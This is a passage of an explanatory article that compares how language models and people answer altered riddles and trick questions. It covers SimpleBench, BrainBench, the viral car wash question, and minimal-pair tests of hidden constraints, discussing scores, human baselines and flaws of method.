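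Moving a puzzle to a new setting can't show whether a model took the altered condition for a misprint. A model that corrects misprints has to recognize the original puzzle first, so it too would do better in an unfamiliar setting. The wrong answers are more informative. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken 300 kg for a misprint, it should have planned for a 100 kg boat, but it repeated the 300 kg limit and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. Goodside's phrase "emphatically male" is also hard to mistake for a misprint.

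### How people and newer models do

The results so far are for models released by spring 2025. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested both newer models and people with riddles. It took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain the story.

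Nine models answered every riddle ten times. The 100 human participants, recruited through Princeton University, each answered three original and three altered riddles, with no time limit. To measure how well the models had memorized the originals, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest word for word. The last column shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly.

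| | Original riddles: correct | Altered riddles: correct | Originals recalled almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |

People did better when the trick was removed, while every model did worse. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, because across both kinds of riddle the models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%. In about nine in ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. The grading was fairly generous, accepting, for example, the answer that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday.

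Since people got four out of five altered riddles right, most of the riddles must have been clear enough, which makes ambiguity and misprints less convincing explanations of models' errors, at least for this set. Other sets include stranger questions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. The solver has to choose whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald, and many people would hesitate too.

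People also sometimes give a familiar answer without noticing that the question has changed. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer two, although Noah built the ark. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares this "Moses illusion" to the altered surgeon riddle and argues that such errors don't prove that a model can't reason. This seems right, since plenty of people who fall for the Moses question can reason well.

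Fascendini and colleagues' results don't show how often people would make this mistake with riddles they know by heart. Most participants apparently didn't know the riddles, and the researchers excluded eight responses from people who did. The models' training data included many of the riddles. Researchers could make a closer comparison by teaching people the originals and giving them the altered versions some weeks later.

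### When more exposure makes a model worse

A model that has often seen "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" with the right answer is more likely to answer it correctly. But when a puzzle has been altered, knowing the original can cause the error. Fascendini and colleagues compared how well each model recalled a riddle with how well it solved the original and altered versions. Each standard deviation of better recall was associated with 43% higher odds of solving the original and 24% lower odds of solving the altered version, after adjusting for overall model ability and riddle difficulty. This is only a correlation, but it fits what graders saw in the solutions to the unpuzzles.

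This may be why Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that recalled few of the riddles, did better on the altered ones than the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. But memorizing a riddle doesn't make the error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered versions right. Google may have trained it on altered puzzles, or the model may simply follow a question's wording more closely, but we can't tell which from these scores.

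The problem also appears in medical ethics cases. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered such cases, as well as riddles, and ran each question ten times on seven models. They report that the models often gave the "expected" answer instead of adapting to the details of the case (quoted in Mind Matters, 2025). A doctor or patient who asks about an unusual case could therefore get advice meant for a more typical one.

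A patch could also cause the opposite error. After training on Goodside's riddle, a model might answer that the surgeon is the father even in the original riddle, where the father is dead, so a tester needs to ask both versions.

### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning models scored higher on the unpuzzles than most ordinary models, with 59.8% for o1 and 74.2% for o3, compared with 19.6% for GPT-4o. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found a similar difference on 149 variants of 25 puzzles, where o3 got 59.7% right and GPT-4o 29.5%. Of these variants, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. cpldcpu observed that models had improved, especially with o1, and suggested that writing out steps lets a model correct an earlier mistake.

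These comparisons are between different models, so reasoning training may not be the only cause. RoR-Bench allows closer comparisons, and there reasoning made little difference to the altered problems:

| Model | Originals | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, without reasoning | 73.7% | 21.4% |
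| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 81.9% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from V3 | 86.5% | 22.7% |

The training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 raised its score on the originals by almost 15 points but on the altered problems by only 4. Reasoning probably helps only if it takes the changed condition into account. Otherwise the model may just work through the famous solution more carefully. Even o1 gave almost exactly the original solution to 22 of the 97 unpuzzles. Global Nerdy describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT reasoned for 17 seconds and then explained how to ferry a wolf, a goat and a burrito across a river, although the user had never said that anyone wanted to cross.

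All of these reasoning results come from models that are now well over a year old. Fascendini and colleagues tested newer models but report that none used a reasoning mode, and their prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly still tended to give the famous kind of answer when they responded right away, but they may do much better when they reason first. Anyone could check this by running the same models with reasoning switched on, since the researchers have published all 60 riddles.

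## SimpleBench and BrainBench

Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, launched SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, in 2024. It has 213 questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording, each with six possible answers. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks "the most realistic answer", and includes an instruction to think step by step first. Fascendini and colleagues instead asked models for a quick answer. A model's SimpleBench score is its average over five runs of the whole test.

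Ten of the questions are public. Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions* includes one about Beth, who put whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of each minute. She added four in the first minute, five in the second, an unstated number in the third and none in the fourth. She added an average of five per minute while the pan "was frying a crispy egg". How many whole ice cubes were in the pan at the end of the third minute: 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 or 5?

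The answer is 0, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg melts ice and no cube is still whole. The options also include two numbers that come from the arithmetic. An average of five over four minutes gives 20 cubes in total, which means Beth added 20 − 4 − 5 = 11 in the third minute.

The other public questions, listed under SimpleBench's *Try Yourself*, use similar tricks. One changes the classic puzzle about a liar and a truth-teller into one about two sisters who both lie. In another, a glove falls out of a car on a bridge. The question gives the speed of the river below, but the glove would land on the road. In a third, John is alone in a bathroom when he sees a light bulb fall on the head of a bald man in the mirror. The question asks whether John should text the man an apology, but the man is John himself.

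### From 27% to 87%

In September 2024 Philip described the test in Freethink's *No, LLMs still can’t reason like humans. This simple test reveals why*. He argued that models fail because they "model language, not reality", but thought scores could improve noticeably if models checked their reasoning before answering. The top score has more than tripled since then.

| Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
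| September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% |
| October 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, Mikhail Doroshenko reported in his newsletter that it had beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6%, so no model had reached the baseline by then. At that point, the SimpleBench team still wrote on its website that people outperformed every model it had tested. On September 8, two models on the leaderboard were above the human baseline, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, which scored 86.5%. The ordinary GPT-6 Astra was just below the baseline at 83.6%.

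Reasoning training probably explains some of the rise. On SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.9%, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was trained from, scored 18.9%. That 12-point gain is three times what the same training added on RoR-Bench's altered problems. But a later version of V3 reached 27.2%, though it was still not a reasoning model, and switching on reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 44.9% to 46.4%. Claude's gain may be small partly because the standard prompt already makes ordinary models write out their steps.

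A hint in the prompt explains little of the rise in scores. The SimpleBench team wrote a prompt to maximize scores on its own test, and it helped only slightly.

### Correcting for guessing

Someone who picks at random among six options gets one question in six right, or 16.7%. GPT-4o's 17.8% was therefore hardly better than guessing. To remove the expected benefit of guessing, testers can rescale a score *s* so that random guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%:

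corrected score = (*s* − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6).

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives (0.764 − 0.167) / 0.833, or about 71.7%. Some websites publish the corrected figure and others the original, so two SimpleBench scores circulate for the same model. The correction doesn't change the order of the models, but it also has to be applied to the human score, which falls from 83.7% to 80.4%. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's corrected score with the uncorrected human score gives a gap of 12 points, but the gap is 7 points when neither score is corrected and about 9 when both are.

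The formula assumes that a model without the right answer picks at random. This is doubtful on SimpleBench, because the wrong options include the results of tempting calculations. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, and random guessing on all 1,065 answers would almost never score below 13%, so the model seems to have picked the tempting options instead. A model that does this gets fewer answers right by chance than the formula subtracts, so the corrected scores are probably somewhat too low.

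### A baseline from nine people

The 83.7% score comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school math. Each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. Even if all nine were equally good at the test, chance alone means the true average for people like them could be anywhere from about 79% to 89%. If some were much better than others, the range is wider.

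Claude Fable 5.1's score and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6% both fall inside that range, so we can't say when models overtook this group of people, or be sure that they have. SimpleBench's *Simple Bench Public* quotes Philip and his co-author Hemang as saying that their small, self-funded team couldn't afford enough volunteers for a statistically robust human average.

The human average also depends on who takes the test. In *Simple Bench*, an early version of the website, Philip wrote that English speakers, including smart high-school students, could score over 90%. In the Freethink article, he reported an average of 92% for a handful of people who took the full test, but admitted that they were more motivated and curious than most. No model on the September 2026 leaderboard had reached 92%, though models had passed Philip's other human average.

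The same problem affects other tests. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* discusses a set of visual puzzles. Nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and on average about 4.8 of them solved it. This puts the average person at 53% or lower, a score GPT-5.2 had beaten, but the test's makers reveal little about how they recruited participants. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* adds that an average doesn't show how much people differ. A model that beats the average by 20% might be slightly better than a typical person or better than almost everyone.

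The SimpleBench team has about one human answer per question, so it also can't tell whether people missed a question because they were careless or because the question was unclear. Li, Zhang and colleagues could screen out unclear scenarios because five people had judged each one.

### What private questions protect against

Philip kept the questions private so that models couldn't memorize the answers. This works well against accidental contamination, so answers found online probably don't explain the rise from 27% to 87%.

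It protects less well against a developer who wants a high score. Philip produces the scores himself, as he mentions in Signal to Noise's *Kimi K2-Thinking Simple Bench + AI Explained app*. To test a closed model, he must send the questions to the company that runs it, and the November 2025 leaderboard has more than a dozen entries from OpenAI alone. A company could find the questions in its records, work out the answers and train on them. There is no evidence that any company has done this.

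A developer could practice for the test without the private questions, though. The ten public ones show the style: a busy story, some irrelevant numbers and an everyday fact that settles the answer. Staff or another model could write thousands more. Philip suggested in 2024 that the failures he was finding could help improve the training data of new models. By that December, *A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench* (2024) had made the benchmark an explicit target for better reasoning methods.

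Practice of this kind could fix the errors generally if the invented questions were varied enough, but it could also just train a model to avoid the straightforward answer. If Beth had put her ice cubes in a bowl in the freezer, the right answer would be 20, and a model with that habit might still answer 0. None of the ten public questions is paired with a variant like this, so a high score on them can't rule out the habit. The answer options also help the model a little, because they include the sensible answer, which a user asking for advice doesn't supply.

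### BrainBench

Tang published BrainBench in March 2026 with all 100 questions open to everyone. There are five questions in each of 20 categories, and each category has its own trap. For example:

- **Broken device:** The internet connection is down. Should the user google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider? Googling needs the connection.
- **Implicit physical constraint:** A rental car has to go back to an agency across the street. Should the user walk or drive? This is the car wash question in another form.
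- **Default assumption:** The question leaves out a detail that people tend to fill in from a stereotype, such as the sex of a surgeon.

The models received each question without a system prompt or a list of options, and another language model graded their replies. Tang reports accuracy (the share of all answers that were right) and consistency (the share of questions a model got right on every try). *Humanity's First Exam* also gives credit only for questions a model gets right consistently.

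| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24% |

The paper describes ten tries per question, but its results list 300 answers per model, which is three per question. A model is more likely to answer consistently over three tries than over ten, so these figures would probably be lower with more tries.

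Together, the two measures indicate whether a model tends to fail the same questions every time or only sometimes. GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right on all three tries, accounting for 189 of its 212 correct answers. The other 23 correct answers were spread over the remaining 37 questions, so it must have failed at least 14 questions on every try. Asking again wouldn't have helped a user with those. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right slightly more often overall but was less consistent, with 49 correct answers on the 42 questions it didn't always get right.

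Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.4, which Tang takes as a sign of fundamental differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. With only 100 questions, a gap that small could easily be chance. The 31-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is far too large to be chance. BrainBench didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-5.4, so the model can't have learned the answers from it. But GPT-5.4 may have seen similar questions, because Tang based the categories partly on failures that people had already shared online.

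#### Results by category

The models did worst on implicit physical constraints and on questions about what someone can see from a given position, averaging 40% on both. Tang calls this close to chance, but older and newer models scored very differently. On implicit physical constraints, both GPT-4o models scored 0%, while the six newer models averaged 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73%.

The easiest category was exponential growth, at 95%. Tang suggests that models have seen many classic examples, such as the puzzle about lily pads that double every day. If so, training on well-known questions helped models answer new ones, at least when the new ones were this similar.

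Reasoning added about three points to the overall scores of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but scores in single categories changed much more. Claude's score rose by 33 points on questions about what a speaker really means and fell by 20 on questions about the exact scope of a word. GPT-5.4's score fell by 27 points on everyday physics. Tang concludes that models can overthink a question and abandon a correct first answer. This may be true, since Gema and colleagues saw something similar with distracting details, but each category has only 15 answers per model, so the 27-point drop is a difference of four answers.

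Tang also translated the questions into Chinese. Average accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so the errors don't depend much on English wording. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 77.3% to 83.3%.

#### Are the answers right?

BrainBench has no human baseline. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but didn't test this, and some results suggest that a few questions or official answers are faulty. All eight models failed three of the questions on every try. Tang describes these as shared blind spots, but errors in the answer key would produce the same result. On questions with several negations, GPT-4o mini, one of the two weakest models overall, scored highest at 73%, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored lowest at 47%. With so few answers per category, this could be chance, or GPT-5.4 may have given correct answers that the key counts as wrong. Since the questions are public,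 a few dozen volunteers could check the questions and answers in an afternoon.

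## The car wash question

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which was wrong because he needed the car with him to wash it there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a discussion of his post on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments.

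The car wash question needs no special knowledge, and anyone with a chatbot could try it in a minute. But most posts about it showed a single answer from one chat app, which is poor evidence of how often a model gets it wrong. BrainBench's rental-car question, published the following month, uses the same trick.

### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, ran a larger test within days, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper sent the question to 53 models without a system prompt, and each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 chose to drive.

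Opper then asked every model ten more times. Only five chose to drive every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 sometimes did, and 33 never did. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were always wrong. Opper used each provider's default settings, so the models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

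Some correct choices were not based on the need to have the car at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar argued that driving 50 meters is cleaner than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. It chose to drive in the single run, but in the ten later runs it made the same argument and chose to walk.

Opper published its results on February 19, four days after Kévin's viral post. Developers had almost no time to train a model on the question, so the five models that always got it right probably hadn't learned the answer from the post, though they may have been trained on similar questions.

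### How people answered

Many people who saw the results said humans would fail too, so Opper had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but the correct number from the article's scores is 46, because seven models were right at least eight times out of ten.

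felix089, in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, posted the results on Hacker News, where readers argued about the 71.5%. One objected that careless participants might have pressed the first button they saw, and that nobody had asked them for their reasons. felix089 and a Rapidata account replied that the company does screen its participants.

Carelessness probably explains only a small part of the result, and many people seem to have read the question and still chosen to walk. A random guess is wrong half the time, so guessing alone would produce 28.5% wrong answers only if 57% of the participants guessed. If 15% guessed, about 25% of the others chose to walk.

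Other readers blamed the question, which leaves out where the car is. People also normally ask whether to walk or drive only when both would work, so some readers thought the best response was to ask what the user meant.

The missing information about the car's location may have caused some of the errors, but most remained after Jo supplied it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving when it received only the question. When Jo added that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 tries.

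The objection is much stronger against some of the versions people shared. On Hacker News, emi2k01 posted one that mentions a car wash 100 meters away but never says that anyone wants to wash a car. The model recommended walking. Another user, rtfeldman, replied that a person who asks this in good faith probably has some other reason to go there, such as a new job. A third user then posted a model's reply to a version that did mention washing the car, and it also recommended walking. rtfeldman called that "a much better test".

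### Did developers fix the famous wording?

In the IBM article, Marina Danilevsky said that the car wash question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. A common version of this claim is that developers fixed models' answers to the viral wording, but the models still failed on variants. Showing this would require asking the same models the viral question and its variants many times, before and after an update. The published retests fall well short of this, but they give some idea of what happened.

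Christopher Horrocks ran the most systematic tests, asking chat apps a close copy of the question on March 22, in April and on May 3. In this version, the user's car is dirty and the carwash is 100 feet away. In *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks reports trying each setting of each app once, in a new chat, then deleting the chat so that the test would be less likely to affect later answers. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 34 wrong answers out of 89, including 21 out of 51 in the May round.

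Two changes between rounds seem to be due to updates. In April, DeepSeek R1's reasoning included the fact that the car had to be at the carwash, but it then treated the question as a riddle and the answer was "walk". In May it again treated the question as a riddle, but the answer was "drive". Mistral's app got worse, because Mistral 3 was right in two of its three modes in March and its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, was right in none of three in May.

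With one try per setting, though, chance could easily produce these changes. A model that is right half the time will go from wrong to right in a quarter of such comparisons. Horrocks also doesn't claim to know why DeepSeek R1's answer changed.

The results for OpenAI's models are more informative because they agree with each other. With "thinking" off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 answered correctly. If OpenAI tried to patch the question in the eleven weeks after Kévin's post, the patch didn't cover this close copy when thinking was off.

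Opper later set up a website where visitors can ask many models the same question. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll with the viral wording, 22 models chose to walk and 12 to drive. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which changed 50 meters to 50 yards, 31 of 48 models chose to walk. About 65% of the models that chose an option were wrong in each poll, so the viral wording was no easier than the altered one. This is weak evidence that models haven't been fixed for the viral wording alone, because the polls used different sets of models and a model that had learned the viral answer would probably recognize the version in yards.

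Danilevsky's claim was nevertheless too broad, since many models still failed the original question after it had spread widely online. A correct answer isn't always a sign of progress, because a model can choose to drive for the wrong reason. In another Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, the car wash was 8,500 meters away, and 44 of 46 models chose to drive. The two Amazon models listed first explained that 8,500 meters is a long walk.

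Some models recognize the test. In Opper's *i need to wash my car*, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly and called the question "a well-known AI reasoning test", citing web pages about it. It had looked the answer up, so its response is not evidence about its training.

Users have also shared many anecdotes about the same model giving different answers in different settings. One Hacker News user reported that in the Claude app, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended walking, although it was right ten times out of ten in Opper's test. With the app's memory and the user's biographical details switched off, it recommended driving. These were single tries, but Jo's experiments show that text placed before a question can greatly affect the answer.

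### Prompts that fix the car wash question

Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, an app that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk". To find out which part of the app's instructions was responsible, Jo tried six system prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each, asking about a car wash 100 meters away.

| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
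| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

STAR stands for situation, task, action and result. Job applicants use it to structure their interview answers, and here the model had to fill in the four parts in order. Jo thinks the task line made the difference. In all 17 correct answers from the fourth prompt, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described it as getting the person there. Once the model has written down the hidden constraint that the car must get to the car wash, the rest of the answer can build on it.

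The difference between 6 and 17 correct answers is too large to be chance, but the difference between 17 and 20 could be, so we can't tell whether the extra facts and background added anything to STAR.

Jo soon found that InterviewMate itself was recommending walking. By then its prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, with STAR in the middle. The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), compares this prompt with the ten-line STAR prompt on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model recommended driving in all 100 tries of a final check with the short prompt, but with the long one it did so in 0 of 20 tries for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

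The long prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Jo argues that such instructions made the model answer before it had reasoned. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four STAR steps, noticed that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive.

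This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The long prompt also made the model play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test prompts of intermediate length or move STAR to a different place. Jo didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR either, so the newer model may account for some or all of the perfect score. Jo later withdrew the suggestion that STAR explained InterviewMate's original answer, which hadn't been reproducible.

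Both studies used only a question whose right answer is "drive", so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would also have scored 100%.

### Salience bias

Wu and colleagues published their 1,145 impossible requests in July 2026. They call the error salience bias, meaning that conspicuous details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating before it has checked whether the task is possible. Their requests include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and paying with a photograph of banknotes.

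Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and eight of the twelve models avoided the trap less than 30% of the time. The study also separated answers that missed the problem from answers that mentioned it and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did the task without mentioning the problem in 28.6% of cases and mentioned it but still did the task in another 44.0%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 31.1% and 13.5%. Training GLM-5.1 to detect more problems would therefore fix less than half of its errors, and fixing the rest would require training it to act on the problems it detects.

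Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar answers to the car wash question. In Opper's test, it wrote that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", but then chose walking.

Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts greatly reduced the errors. But all 1,145 of their requests are impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. To tell whether a prompt has improved a model's judgment, a tester also needs similar requests that are possible.

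### How much the constraint counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of case. When they varied the distance, the need for the car shifted a model's preference toward driving, but distance still affected that preference. The measurements show why a model's answer does not reliably indicate how much that need influenced it.

The researchers added the word "Final:" where the model's answer would begin and computed the probabilities that the model would continue with "WALK" and with "DRIVE". The score *s* is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so a score of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. The table shows the scores for four of the seven models.

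| Model | *s* for coffee, 10 m away | *s* for the car wash, 10 m away | Average shift over all distances | Shortest distance at which the model favored driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

When asked about getting coffee ten meters away, Qwen3-32B was about 4,400 times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive". When asked about the car wash, it was still 134 times as likely to answer "walk", so the constraint reduced the ratio by a factor of 33 without changing the answer.

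The constraint affected Qwen3-4B about four times as much, on the logarithmic scale, as GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly only because it barely favored walking without the constraint. A developer could therefore get a model to answer the car wash question correctly by slightly reducing its general tendency to favor walking, even if the constraint affected its answer no more than before.

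GPT-OSS-120B favored driving in all six of Li and colleagues' wordings of the question, but it chose to drive in only one of ten tries in Opper's test. The tests used different wordings and distances. Opper also let the model write out its reasoning, while Li and colleagues measured its preference before it had written anything. The result for a single model on nearly the same question can therefore depend on how the tester measures it.

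The researchers also replaced parts of the question to see which mattered more. An early version of the paper reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal of washing the car. This range matches the results they got with drastic replacements, changing "100m" to "100km" and washing the car to buying a coffee. With milder replacements, the ratio was much smaller for several models and only 0.5 for one. The researchers now use these ratios only as a rough ranking.

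The models' difficulty with the car wash doesn't extend equally to all hidden constraints. In one sweep, a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed, and five of six models rejected it at every price. In another, the user had to get a large purchase home, and four of six models never recommended carrying it home on foot, whatever the distance.

### HOB, a test with 500 prompts

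To cover more kinds of errand, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. Its prompts combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint:

- **Presence:** something has to be there, like the car at the car wash.
- **Capability:** the method can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
- **Validity:** a necessary condition doesn't hold, as when a car with a flat tire can't be driven.
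- **Scope:** the business doesn't offer the service, like a gas station that doesn't repair tires.
- **Procedure:** a step or a time is wrong, as when the store has already closed.

Of the 500 prompts, 142 are basic scenarios in which a constraint applies, and 141 are rewritten so that it doesn't apply. The rest vary how strong the cue is or how openly they state the constraint, or serve as controls. The researchers asked 14 models each prompt ten times and had one of the 14, Qwen3-32B, grade all the replies.

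On the basic scenarios, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but they answered only 69.3% of the scenarios correctly in all ten tries. Presence constraints, the kind in the car wash question, were the hardest, at 61.5%, compared with 93.3% for validity constraints.

The models did worse when the constraint was absent, with 73.9% of answers correct. This suggests that they were too cautious, but HOB can't establish it because the rewritten prompts change more than the constraint, so a different answer could have several causes. In one basic scenario, for example, the user wants to have a car washed before a road trip, while in the rewritten version the user is picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. When people regraded a sample of the replies, they also agreed with the automatic grader less often on the rewritten prompts than on the others.

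A few prompts have a more basic problem. In the version of the car wash scenario with the strongest cue, the question is only whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters from the user's front door. The prompt doesn't mention washing a car, but the answer key lists "drive" as correct. This is the flaw rtfeldman pointed out in emi2k01's version, and walking is arguably the better answer here.

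### CORE-100, a test with minimal pairs

Li and colleagues built CORE-100 to remove these problems. Each of its 100 scenarios has an Active version, in which the hidden constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which one edited fact makes it irrelevant. The two versions differ in length by at most two words, while HOB's pairs differed by ten on average. Two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed in each pair. The model picks one of two actions, so a simple program can grade its answer.

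The 22 people who rated and audited the scenarios received training and $35 an hour, and no rater saw two versions of a scenario in the same round. The researchers' own car wash scenario seems to be missing from the final set. The candidate with its number failed validation, was rewritten once, and failed again. The paper doesn't give the exact reason, but the failures support the view that the famous question is less clear-cut than it looks. Other questions of the same kind passed, including one about whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tires fitted on a car.

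For each model, the researchers calculated two rates:

- p_A is the share of answers to the Active versions that choose the cautious action, which is the one the constraint requires (driving, for example).
- p_R is the share of answers to the Removed versions that choose the same action, although nothing requires it any longer.

A good model has a high p_A and a low p_R. The difference between them is called selectivity:

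S = p_A − p_R.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on the two versions. The score is p_A on the Active versions and 1 − p_R on the Removed ones, so

balanced accuracy = (p_A + 1 − p_R) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2.

GPT-5.4 has a p_A of 0.92 and a p_R of 0.31. Its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 80.5%. Testing only the Active versions would have given an accuracy of 92%.

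A model that always answers "drive" has a p_A of 1, so it gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of questions like the viral one. But its p_R is also 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The table shows all ten models, ordered by selectivity. The last column gives p_A for the 16 scenarios with a presence constraint.

| | p_A | p_R | S | p_A, presence only |
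|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.60 |
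| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.28 |

All ten models applied a constraint that was absent more often than they missed one that was present (p_R > 1 − p_A). Scoring both versions also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by p_A but fourth by selectivity.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher selectivity than the human raters, and its lead of 0.009 is far too small to be meaningful. People also leaned toward the cautious action, though less than any of the models. This may be sensible when the question leaves some doubt, because driving unnecessarily wastes only a little fuel, while walking when the car is needed wastes the trip. The models' over-caution is an error by the test's standard, but often a less harmful one than recommending a walk to the car wash.

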